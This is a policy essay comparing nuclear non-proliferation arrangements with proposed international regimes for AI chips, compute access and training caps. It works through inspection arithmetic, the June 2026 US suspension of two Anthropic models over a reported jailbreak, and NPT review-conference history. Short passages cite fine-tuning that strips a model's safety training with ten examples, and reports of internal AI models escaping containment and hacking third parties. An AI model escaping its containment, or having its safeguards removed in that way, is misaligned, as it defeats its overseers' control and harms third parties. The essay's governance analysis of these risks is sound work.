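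*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) builds on the rule in Article III that bars members from supplying nuclear material without safeguards. Under its proposed Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that met the safeguards of a new International AI Agency. States that failed could qualify later. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks active participation by five chip producers (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would be enough. They would begin with a registry of chips, which could start with reports from only six companies, then add audits and security features in the chips. They would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage.

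Belfield expects critics to call this an unfair divide, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that might resent it. He replies that American export controls already restrict chips worldwide, and that his agreement would at least give China a way to get those controls loosened. That would be an improvement for China, but for a country that can already buy all the chips it wants, the agreement would only add a condition to buying them.

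Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, stay closest to the nuclear treaty. Their "NPT+" would confine the most powerful AI to a club of major powers, set norms for how the club used it, and compensate everyone else. The compensation could include access to the models through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the supplier's computers. They conclude that it is too early to choose between NPT+, inspection of all countries and a single international monopoly. They also expect pressure from inside the club, because companies there will want to sell to countries outside it. Western governments loosened export controls after the Cold War, when they replaced CoCom, a strict committee on exports to the Soviet bloc, with the Wassenaar Arrangement.

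The draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also regulates trade in the AI chips that it reserves for members. Members could normally sell chips to each other if they gave the new international agency 14 days' notice and a chance to watch the transfer. Sales to non-members would normally be refused. Sales of chip-making machines would not be approved by default, even between members. The agency would first assess whether the buyer might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Nuclear suppliers are similarly more cautious about selling enrichment equipment than reactors. Members would also have no right to use a model trained by another member without the owner's consent.

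In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick treat conditional access as one tool within a set of overlapping institutions, so it does not have to be a single treaty.

| Proposal | What a state must do | What it receives | Who could end its access |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe | Regulate advanced AI and help keep it from non-members | Model use, computing capacity, help with a domestic industry or cash | The other members, by expelling it |
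| Belfield | Meet an international agency's safeguards | Permission to import many of the best chips | Chip-exporting states, acting on the agency's findings |
| Emery‑Xu and colleagues | Leave the most powerful AI to the major powers | Compensation and remote use of models | The major powers |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Obey the same training limits as everyone else | Permission to own monitored chips and buy more | The international agency |

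Only the NPT+ requires some states to give up what others may keep. Under O'Keefe's and Belfield's plans, a state that behaved well could train models as large as it could afford, and the draft treaty bans large training runs for all its members. Belfield's phrase "an NPT for AI" therefore overstates how closely his agreement resembles the NPT. His agreement is similar to the NPT's export rules but does not divide states into two classes.

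Cost might create two classes of states anyway. Belfield estimated in 2024 that by 2030 the largest training run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, requiring tens of millions of H100-equivalents, five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Few governments could pay for that. Most would be promising not to do something they were already unable to do, as NPT members without a reactor did, and the leading compute states might conclude that they owed them little in return. But a country that cannot train a leading model still loses a great deal if it cannot use one.

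### Four kinds of access

The proposals mix benefits that work very differently: chips within a country's borders, computing power rented abroad, the use of finished models, and a share of revenue.

A data centre on national soil is the closest equivalent of a reactor. In both cases, the state owns expensive equipment, runs it with its own staff and can keep running it if the supplier withdraws. But a power reactor cannot enrich uranium, and extracting the plutonium it produces requires a separate plant, whereas the chips that run a model can also train one. In this respect, a large data centre is closer to an enrichment plant.

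Chips also lose their value faster than reactors, which can run for sixty years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of AI hardware falls by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a given budget buys 2.9 times as much computing after three years (1 ÷ 0.7³). A country cut off from new chips for three years would keep its old ones, but they would provide only about a third of the computing power that its neighbours could buy for the same money. Belfield relies on this for enforcement, since a state cannot escape an embargo by stockpiling chips. It could still copy better training methods, which also work on old chips.

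Renting compute abroad resembles holding a share in a foreign enrichment plant, such as Iran's stake in Eurodif. The renter chooses the model and the data, but the owner controls the building. Many countries already depend on such arrangements. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites a study by Lehdonvirta and colleagues that found public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres that a provider rents out, in only 39 countries. Regions in 30 of those countries offered AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 regions with such chips, and all other countries combined had 52. The study distinguishes a "Compute North", with chips suited to training, from a "Compute South", with chips suited mainly to running finished models, and a "Compute Desert", with neither. The market has already produced roughly the division that a compute treaty might formalise.

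Using a finished model is the closest equivalent to receiving delivered fuel, because the supplier does the sensitive work and the customer gets the product. But a utility can store fuel, whereas access through an API leaves the customer nothing to store, so it is more like importing electricity by cable. If the supplier instead hands over the model's trained parameters, the file never runs out, unlike fuel, and nobody can take it back as Russia takes back Bushehr's used fuel.

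A customer with the parameters can also change the model. Gomes cites experiments by Qi and colleagues (2024), who used OpenAI's own customisation service to break down a model's safety training with as few as ten specially written examples, for less than $0.20. Even a supplier that does not hand over its parameters therefore has to watch what customers do if it lets them retrain the model.

A share of revenue has no counterpart in Article IV. It is the safest benefit for the supplier, because the recipient learns nothing about training models from money and an embargo can stop the recipient from buying chips. But the total would have to be very large to give each person much. Suppose AI companies had revenue of $1 trillion a year and paid 5 percent of it to countries other than the United States and China. Those countries have about 6.5 billion people, so each person's share would be less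 than $8 a year. A teacher or a clinic might gain far more than that from using a good model, so poorer states have a reason to ask for models and compute before cash.

| Kind of access | Nearest nuclear equivalent | If the supplier stops | Risk to the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips on national soil | Reactor, with some features of an enrichment plant | Existing chips keep working but fall behind | Recipient trains a forbidden model |
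| Rented compute abroad | Share in a foreign enrichment plant | Work stops at once | Tenant disguises a forbidden run |
| Finished model through an API | Electricity from abroad | Service stops at once | Misuse through the supplier's own system |
| Finished model as a downloaded file | Fuel that never runs out | Recipient keeps the model | Recipient removes the safeguards |
| Share of revenue | None in the treaty | Payments stop | Little |

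The benefits a recipient could keep using after a dispute with its supplier are also the ones it could misuse or take with it if it left the agreement. O'Keefe warns that a state might leave and "still walk away with shared assets". He says that sharing must both empower recipients and withstand their defection, but does not explain how.

The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would require a member that wanted to leave to give twelve months' notice, four times as long as under the NPT, and to use that year to surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The NPT has no comparable requirement, and North Korea kept its reactor when it announced its withdrawal. A government that had decided to leave might refuse to comply. As a last resort, the draft would let other members sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware if they had credible evidence that someone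 was using it to develop superintelligence. A state offered chips on these terms would know that accepting them could one day make its data centres a military target.

### Telling permitted use from forbidden use

Article IV depends on outsiders being able to tell peaceful use from work on a weapon. This is fairly easy with enriched uranium, because inspectors can take a sample and measure the share of uranium-235. A chip keeps no comparable record of what it has computed.

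Consider a country of 50 million people that receives 10,000 H100s for a public AI service. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. With a model of 70 billion parameters, and chips running at a fifth of their peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the service could produce

10,000 × (2 × 10¹⁴) ÷ (2 × 7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 14 million tokens a second,

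or about 25,000 tokens a day for every inhabitant. That is a useful national service. Now suppose the government secretly switches the chips to training, at 40 percent of peak speed. They would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in

10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 250,000 seconds,

which is less than three days. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of bomb-ready material within a month and of low-enriched uranium within a year. Inspectors who visited a data centre monthly could miss a forbidden run completely. Emery‑Xu and colleagues want the same early warning for AI that safeguards are meant to give for uranium, but here other states would have only days to react. For this reason the draft treaty calls for continuous monitoring at every declared site.

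#### Limits on the connections between chips

One way to separate the two uses is to restrict how fast chips can communicate. In a large training run, many groups of chips each process part of the data, then exchange their proposed changes to the model's parameters before the next step. A group running a finished model for customers only has to receive questions and send back text. Slow connections between groups should therefore severely hamper training but barely affect the service to customers.

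To see how large the difference could be, suppose 100 groups of 16 H100s try to train a model with 70 billion parameters, processing 4 million tokens per step. Suppose also that the regime caps each group's outside connection at 25 gigabits a second, the figure the draft treaty uses in defining a cluster.

- Each group handles 40,000 tokens. At 40 percent of peak speed, this takes 2.6 seconds.
- Each group must then send out a proposed change for every parameter. At two bytes each, that comes to 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits, which takes 45 seconds.

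Each step now takes about 48 seconds, compared with 2.6 for the computing alone, so the run takes 18 times as long. The same connection has many thousands of times the capacity needed to carry text for a public service. Belfield suggests using this difference in export policy by letting members sell chips with limited networking to states that they would not trust with ordinary ones.

How well the separation works depends on the training methods available. In 2023 Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which separated groups of chips train independently and rarely exchange updates. In tests on small models, it matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication. If it worked equally well in the example above, the groups would compute for about 1,300 seconds between exchanges and lose 45 seconds to each one. The slowdown would shrink from 18-fold to about 3 percent. The method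 may work less well on the largest models, but a treaty could not rely on that.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* evidently recognizes the problem, because its draft treaty restricts research on training spread across many sites. The treaty also lets the agency limit the chips' speed, memory and numerical precision. If these measures did not provide enough assurance, members would have to switch the hardware off. A state that had done nothing wrong could therefore lose the use of its own chips because monitoring technology had not advanced enough, a risk that reactor owners do not face under Article IV.

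#### Monitoring the work itself

Inspectors could also check what the chips are doing. Under the draft treaty, they could use cameras, measure power and heat, review the operator's declarations, and repeat a declared task at the agency's own facility to see whether the results match. Belfield describes a test in which a monitor sends random chips a cryptographic puzzle. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The test does not show the monitor any of the customer's data. He also describes chips that slow down or stop unless their digital permit is regularly renewed, and training runs that cannot start until several parties approve.

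Newer training techniques make this monitoring harder. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters towards the better attempts. Generating the attempts is the same operation as serving customers, and it can take up most of the computing. Inspectors who saw only the power use and network traffic might struggle to distinguish a busy chatbot from a model being trained on mathematics. They could learn more by repeating a sample of the declared work, but they would need access to the operator's model and data, which many governments and companies would refuse.

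Emery‑Xu and colleagues think that a regime that tries to sort acceptable from unacceptable computing will be worse at catching violations than one that bans whole, easily recognised classes of it. They point to the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the 1946 American study on which the Baruch Plan drew. The report predicted so many disputes over which nuclear work was acceptable that it recommended that an international body own the dangerous parts outright. A ban on computing clusters above a set size would be similarly simple, but it would also shut out large public services, which need many chips without training anything.

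Peaceful use is easier to separate from other uses when the supplier keeps the hardware. A cloud company can see its customers' contracts, network traffic and bills, and an API provider runs the model itself. Suppliers will therefore prefer to offer remote access, which is also the kind of access they can cut off most easily.

### Whether AI is too general for such a bargain

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, reject the whole approach for three reasons. AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in every part of the economy, while nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. AI also has no ingredient that suppliers can reliably withhold, as they can enriched uranium and plutonium. Finally, the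 value of AI rises gradually with its quality, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

They describe the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody can obtain elsewhere. They consider chips a poor candidate because smugglers move them, Chinese companies are learning to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. They would rather rely on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for technologies everyone uses.

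O'Keefe had conceded the first point a year earlier, writing that AI chips have a much wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. He would therefore exclude models without dangerous capabilities from the agreement, and each country could treat them as it liked. Belfield similarly wants to control only the most advanced AI chips, which he and his co-authors put at less than 1 percent of all high-end chips and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind. A farmer's phone and a bank's servers would not be covered. Narrow rules like these would leave most ordinary computing alone, but they do less to address the most capable models, which also have many uses. The same model might help one customer write software and another break into it.

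Belfield's evidence that suppliers can withhold computing power is stronger than Horowitz and Kahn allow. He reports that each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an advanced chip depend on one to three companies. Suppliers can therefore prevent most countries from getting large numbers of the newest chips for now. Horowitz and Kahn are right that this control is partial and may be temporary, and the smuggling estimates for China support their view. A determined great power can get around the control with difficulty, but a medium-sized country with no chip industry probably cannot, and an access bargain would mainly apply to such countries.

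A model slightly behind the best is still useful, whereas half a nuclear weapon is worthless. States could therefore accept second-best AI systems and still gain a great deal, which makes an exchange easier to design for AI than for weapons. But there is also no natural limit to set on permitted capability, because each small increase brings both a benefit and a risk, and the restricted states will always have a reason to ask for slightly more.

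Open models also make it harder to persuade states to join the regime. If companies publish models nearly as good as the best, membership offers only access to slightly better ones. Gomes reports that the price of using a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A promise of cheap access to older models would therefore give states little reason to join. The leading states would have to either offer something close to their newest systems, which they have the strongest reasons to withhold, or stop the publication of good open models.

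Gomes warns against the second course, arguing that restricting open models without a supervised alternative would push users towards smuggled chips, unapproved software and providers beyond the reach of regulators. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips and that the US Justice Department had broken up by December 2025. The case shows that export controls create a black market, but it is weak evidence of what users would do if they lost access to open models. His conclusion still seems sensible for countries without chips of their own, because a downloaded model is the only kind of advanced AI they can use that a foreign government cannot switch off.

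### The suspension of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly access to a finished model can end. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public earlier that month, with safeguards against its use for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Mythos 5, for a limited group of customers, was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend all use of both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled the models for every customer, including Americans.

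Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a private letter that required Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access, which is less absolute than the ban in Anthropic's statement. The immediate effect was the same because no permissions were in place. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular advanced model.

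The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports for CNN that Amazon, a trusted partner, had found one in Fable. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence, that the technique exposed a few minor and already known software flaws, and that other companies' models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the letter gave no details, so outsiders cannot easily judge who was right.

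The Commerce Department eased the restrictions on Mythos on 26 June for organisations that the government had approved. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, almost nineteen days after the shutdown. In return, according to a letter that Bloomberg saw, Anthropic promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. The White House had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but said that this should not become the long-term default.

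The suspension was far from a complete cut-off, since customers could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors throughout. It also affected American customers, which presumably helped to shorten it. Still, it weakens the case for any plan that offers model use in place of national capability. The order made no distinction between allies and rivals, so it treated a British hospital the same as a Russian ministry. Customers received no warning or hearing, although they had broken no rule and the reason for the order was a possible fault in the product.

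A country running a downloaded model on its own chips would have been unaffected in June. One renting American data centres could have kept running its own models, but the tighter limits of November 2026 on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad show that Washington is willing to use export controls on rented computing power too. A buyer of reactor fuel would have had months to find another supplier.

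### What a guarantee could cover

No government is likely to promise uninterrupted access to a model that might turn out to be dangerous. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but complained that the June decision had not followed a transparent legal process based on technical facts. A treaty could supply some of what was missing by requiring the supplier's government to give its reasons to an international body within days, restrict only the affected functions where possible, keep the previous model available, and treat its own citizens and those of member states alike. Equal treatment may be the most valuable requirement, since a government hesitates longer over a shutdown that hurts its own voters and companies.

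Such rules would still need an exception for urgent threats to security, and the supplier's government would probably insist on judging the urgency itself. The proposals do little to prevent this. O'Keefe's plan lets members expel a state that breaks the rules but provides no remedy for a state that loses access without breaking any, though he suggests that states may want procedures to restrain the "unilateral impulses" of the strongest members. Belfield's agency would certify importers, but the exporting countries would still decide whether to ship. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a wronged member a dispute procedure that starts with a reply from the accused state within 36 hours and a clarification within five days. But the treaty creates no general right to use other members' models, so a suspension like the one in June would not break it.

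A reserve modelled on the nuclear fuel bank would be another form of insurance. An agency could hold copies of advanced models, with enough chips to run them, in a country that was not a leading compute state, and open them to members whose supply had failed for political reasons. But low-enriched uranium in storage is not itself a weapon and stays useful for decades, whereas a stored model may be what the regime is meant to contain and could be out of date within a year. The leading states would probably agree to deposit only older models. Those would keep hospitals and government offices running through a dispute, but a state that had given up its own training programme in exchange for access to the newest systems would not get what it was promised.

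## What the privileged states owe: disarmament and inspection

Access to reactors or AI models compensates the restricted states, but it leaves the privileged states as free as before. A hierarchy becomes reciprocal only if the privileged states also accept limits on their conduct or let others inspect it. Article VI of the NPT calls for disarmament talks, but the treaty requires inspections only for states without nuclear weapons.

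### What Article VI requires

Lawyers distinguish a duty of conduct from a duty of result. A doctor, for example, normally owes a patient competent treatment but does not promise a cure. Governments have argued for decades about which kind of duty Article VI imposes.

Christopher Ford, who also reads Article IV narrowly, argued in *Debating Disarmament* (2007) that Article VI commits members only to pursue negotiations in good faith. The text does not oblige them to conclude any, and the superpowers refused in the 1960s to list the measures they would take. The International Court of Justice went further in a July 1996 advisory opinion, in which its fourteen judges agreed that states must pursue and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Ford replies that advisory opinions are not binding and that the UN General Assembly had asked the court whether using nuclear weapons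 could be lawful, not what Article VI meant.

Ford's reading fits the words better, since no government can promise to conclude a treaty that others may refuse to sign. But even a duty of conduct imposes some requirements. In a 1969 case about the North Sea seabed, the same court held that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not when a party insists on its own position without considering any change. A nuclear-weapon state that refused all talks for years would breach Article VI on either reading.

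It is hard to get a court to apply this standard. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, brought cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In October 2016 the court dismissed all three without ruling on disarmament, because the Marshall Islands had not shown that a legal dispute existed when it filed them. The judges in the British case split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote decided it. The remaining forum is the treaty's review conferences, which work by consensus, so a state accused of neglecting Article VI can block any finding against it.

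### What was promised in 1995 and 2000

The treaty's initial 25-year term gave the non-nuclear-weapon states some leverage. When the term ended in 1995, a majority of members could have chosen another fixed period, with a further decision at its end. Instead, the members agreed without a vote to extend the treaty indefinitely, as part of a package that included a stronger review process, a list of disarmament goals and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The United States, Britain and Russia sponsored the resolution, which helped win over the Arab states.

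The 2000 review conference agreed on a more detailed set of thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals completely.

| Promise | What happened |
|---|---|
| A complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996 (1995) | States signed the treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force |
| Talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons (1995) | Negotiations have never begun |
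| A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction (1995) | No such zone exists, and Israel remains outside the NPT |
| Keep the treaty limiting missile defences and bring START II into force (2000) | The United States left the first in 2002, and the second never took effect |
| Eliminate nuclear arsenals (2000) | Large reductions, but no plan or date for elimination |

The test ban had a better outcome than its legal status suggests. It cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) counted eight that had not done so, and Russia became the ninth when it withdrew its ratification later that year. Governments have still built most of the monitoring network, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. None of the five nuclear-weapon states has announced a test since 1996, although the United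 States accuses China of conducting a secret one in 2020.

The other promises had much less effect, and the non-nuclear-weapon states had little recourse. They had made a permanent legal concession in exchange for political commitments that a later government could drop. The George W. Bush administration disowned several of the thirteen steps, and the 2005 review conference failed partly for that reason. The 2010 conference adopted a new 64-point action plan, but members have not agreed on a final document since.

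### Arsenals and the end of New START

When the treaty took effect in 1970, the world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads. The total rose to about 70,000 in 1986 and then fell to roughly 12,200 by the start of 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is 83 percent below the peak and 68 percent below the 1970 level. Russia and the United States own 87 percent of the remaining warheads. China has about 600, nearly twice as many as in 2020.

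Article VI probably deserves little of the credit for these large reductions, though defenders of the nuclear-weapon states cite them as proof of compliance. Arsenals nearly doubled in the treaty's first sixteen years. They fell once the Cold War was ending, through agreements between Washington and Moscow and cuts each made on its own. The non-nuclear-weapon states had no part in those agreements and could not stop them from lapsing.

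The last of the agreements, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes the argument that followed at the United Nations. Russia and China regretted that the United States had not taken up opportunities to negotiate a successor, and urged it to consider Russia's proposal that both sides respect the old limits for another year. The United States said it had proposed multilateral arms control talks. China's representative, Sun Xiaobo, replied that the United States was trying to shift its responsibility onto others, and that China had "no interest" in such talks. He called the American arsenal the largest, though most estimates put Russia's slightly ahead.

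Each of the three governments could therefore point to an offer it supported and blame another for the lack of negotiations. Article VI makes this easy, because a state needs a partner's cooperation to fulfill a duty to negotiate, and the treaty provides no way to decide whose conditions are unreasonable.

### Why three review conferences failed

Goodman (2026) notes in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that the 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences each deadlocked over a single regional issue. He concludes that the conferences should not focus on regional issues, even if they cannot ignore them.

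The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed weapon-free zone in the Middle East. The 2010 conference had called for a meeting on the zone in 2012, but it never took place. Egypt and other Arab states then sought a firm deadline, and the final draft in 2015 told the UN Secretary-General to convene the meeting by March 2016. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this plan. States were also angry about disarmament. By the end of the conference, more than 100 had endorsed an Austrian pledge to work for a legal prohibition of nuclear weapons, because they no longer expected Article VI to produce one.

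The next conference, which the pandemic delayed until August 2022, failed because of the war in Ukraine. Russian forces had occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, and Russia objected to references to the plant in the draft final document. Many governments thought the draft's passages on disarmament were weak and lacked deadlines, but only Russia refused to accept the document.

In 2026, 130 states negotiated for four weeks. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated his first draft earlier than usual to leave more time for bargaining, and cut it from 13 pages to 8 over five versions. Under paragraph 15 of the last version, Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping criticism of Iran in the text. Iran rejected this criticism and objected that Viet had removed a condemnation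 of the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus. He never put the document to the conference for a decision, so no state formally blocked it.

Other compromises had already weakened the draft. Apparently to satisfy Russia, Viet dropped one paragraph on North Korea's weapons and another on safety at Zaporizhzhia, which upset Japan, South Korea and several European states. Despite their quarrels, the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons. The final version called only for "constructive dialogue" that might help future arms control discussions. The United States also tried to delete the draft's support for the test ban, but failed because the vast majority of members wanted to keep it.

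The draft would also have made the nuclear-weapon states modestly more accountable, by having members hold structured discussions of those states' reports on their own conduct at the next review conference. The plan lapsed because members did not agree on a final document. Ireland complained on behalf of six non-nuclear-weapon states, including Brazil, Egypt and South Africa, that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility when many others had shown a great deal.

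Slow disarmament was therefore not the immediate cause of any of the three failures. The states that complained about it seem to have been ready to accept weak wording in 2022 and 2026, and the governments that prevented agreement were defending other interests. But Goodman's distinction between regional and general issues is less clear for 2015, because the Middle East resolution was part of the deal to extend the treaty in 1995. Arab states were trying to have that promise kept twenty years later.

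Taking regional disputes off the agenda might help members agree on a final document, but it would not bring the nuclear-weapon states closer to disarmament. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that members remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The next review conference is due in 2031, so they will have gone at least 21 years without agreeing on a final document. A compute regime could not leave its FLOP thresholds to such a conference, because one unrelated war could prevent an update for a decade.

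### The prohibition treaty

The states behind the Austrian pledge decided to proceed without the nuclear powers. In July 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. It applies the same rules to every member, banning them all from making, possessing, testing, hosting, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. By late 2025 it had 74 members, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. The members scheduled their first review conference for 30 November to 4 December 2026 in New York, with South Africa presiding.

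The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons was meant to supply the deadlines and verification that Article VI of the NPT lacks. A nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to destroy its weapons under a plan with deadlines. In 2022 the members set a limit of ten years, with a possible extension. An international authority would verify the destruction, but the members have yet to choose one. A state that joins while hosting another country's weapons would have 90 days to get them removed.

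No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The nuclear-weapon states argue that the treaty ignores why countries rely on deterrence. They also argue, correctly as a matter of law, that they have no obligations under an agreement they have not signed. The treaty's supporters expect it to work more slowly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable and by discouraging banks and pension funds from financing the companies that build them. Some financial institutions have adopted such policies, but no arsenal has shrunk as a result.

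Restricted states could respond to a compute hierarchy in the same way, by writing rules that applied to every country and inviting the leaders to join. They would have slightly more influence than the states that wrote the nuclear ban, because AI companies want to sell in their markets and they could ban models whose training exceeded a certain size. But enforcing such a ban would deny their own citizens useful services, and many governments would be reluctant to do that.

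### Why inspections bind only one side

A nuclear-weapon state may lawfully make weapons, so inspectors would have proved little by finding that its power stations were peaceful. The Soviet Union also refused to allow international inspectors on its territory. The superpowers therefore wrote Article III to cover only the states that renounced nuclear weapons.

This put companies in West Germany, Italy and Japan that hoped to sell reactors at a disadvantage. Their governments feared that inspectors would interrupt production, raise costs and carry away industrial secrets, while American and British competitors faced none of these problems. Franz Josef Strauss, West Germany's finance minister, called the treaty a Versailles of cosmic dimensions. West German engineers at Karlsruhe worked on a way to measure nuclear material with instruments at a few strategic points, so that inspectors would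 not have to roam through a plant. The treaty's preamble endorses this approach.

The nuclear-weapon states also offered to accept some inspection themselves. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open all American nuclear facilities to the IAEA except those with direct national security significance, and Britain made a similar offer within days. France, the Soviet Union and China followed in the 1980s. Baker reports that these voluntary offers were critical in easing fears of commercial disadvantage, and that the nuclear-weapon states made similar offers during the negotiations on the Additional Protocol in the 1990s.

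The offers do not make the burden equal. Each nuclear-weapon state decides which sites are eligible and can withdraw them, and the IAEA inspects only a small number because its budget is limited. Still, West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Both had other reasons, above all their dependence on American protection, but the offers, though partly symbolic, seem to have removed a real obstacle. Fears of espionage also proved exaggerated, at least by the IAEA's own account. In a report that Baker quotes, the agency says nobody has substantiated a leak of confidential safeguards information since it began collecting such information under the treaty.

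Nuclear-weapon states have accepted far more intrusive inspections from each other. The Soviet Union refused inspections in the first arms limitation agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites. But from 1987, three treaties let American and Soviet (later Russian) teams visit each other's missile bases, with quotas of 10 to 28 inspections a year. Inspectors mostly used simple methods, such as counting warheads and measuring missiles. At a few factories, about 30 foreign monitors lived nearby and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

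Each government accepted intrusive inspections in exchange for the right to inspect a dangerous rival. Countries such as Mexico or Indonesia had no comparable access to offer, and they never got a role in checking either arsenal.

### Four duties for leading compute states

Under a compute treaty, leading compute states could be asked to cap their training runs, open their data centres to inspectors, accept an expiry date or join a shared pause.

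A **training cap** would avoid the main weakness of Article VI. A state needs a partner to negotiate disarmament, but it can limit its own training runs whatever other states do. If a treaty required the leading AI states to negotiate limits in good faith, nobody could prove a breach after a year of failed talks. A single run above 10²⁷ FLOP would breach a treaty that barred them from training above that level before 2030. The cap could still leave states unequal. If other states had to stay below 10²⁴ FLOP, the leaders could use 1,000 times as much compute in a run, but that ratio could not grow.

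**Inspection of their own data centres** could start with a voluntary offer like Johnson's. Inspection would matter more for AI than it did for reactors, because the leading states' companies compete directly with those of restricted states, and because inspectors could check whether the leaders respected a cap. But Johnson's exception for national security would be harder to limit. Nuclear weapons plants are mostly separate from power stations, whereas a single commercial data centre can serve both banks and intelligence agencies. A government could use the exception to keep inspectors out of most of its largest sites.

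Quotas borrowed from the missile treaties would also give limited assurance. Suppose a leading state declares 100 data centres, five of them are breaking the rules, and inspectors choose different sites at random. With 10 visits a year, the chance of reaching at least one of the five is

1 − (90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96) ≈ 42 percent.

With 28 visits, the chance of catching a violation rises to 81 percent. If only one site is cheating, however, the chance is 10 percent with 10 visits and 28 percent with 28. Inspectors would need 90 visits to reach the 90 percent detection rate that the IAEA seeks for the most sensitive nuclear material. Since a forbidden run may last only days, visits could supplement continuous monitoring but could not replace it.

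An **expiry date** would let the restricted states keep the kind of leverage that the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up in 1995. A compute treaty might lapse after five years unless a majority of the restricted states voted to renew it. The leading states would then have a reason to keep their promises throughout, and the restricted states could renegotiate as the technology changed. The risk is that in the final year, companies in the leading states would order chips for training runs they hoped to start as soon as the treaty lapsed, and other governments might build data centres in case the vote failed. Renewing different parts of the treaty at different times would reduce this risk, because inspections could continue while members argued about the limits.

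A **shared pause** would be the most demanding duty. The Center for American Progress wants the United States and China to explore jointly slowing development of the most advanced AI, to gain time for safety work. It cites recent cases in which companies' internal models escaped containment and hacked third parties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) mentions the related possibility of countries assigning some advanced development to a joint international project and banning it everywhere else.

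A complete stop is easier to check than a limit. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the whole class, so one confirmed missile proved a violation. Under a numerical limit, inspectors would have had to count every missile. A pause on large training runs would have the same advantage, although developers could still hide some training on chips that were serving customers. A pause would also protect restricted states from dangerous systems, but it would not bring them any closer to the leaders unless they could continue to develop AI up to an agreed level.

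| Duty | Nearest nuclear precedent | What restricted states would gain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | US–Russian warhead limits | A gap in training compute that stops growing | Better methods make the cap outdated |
| Inspection of leaders' data centres | Voluntary offers of 1967 | A more equal burden and evidence of compliance | Security exceptions could cover the main sites |
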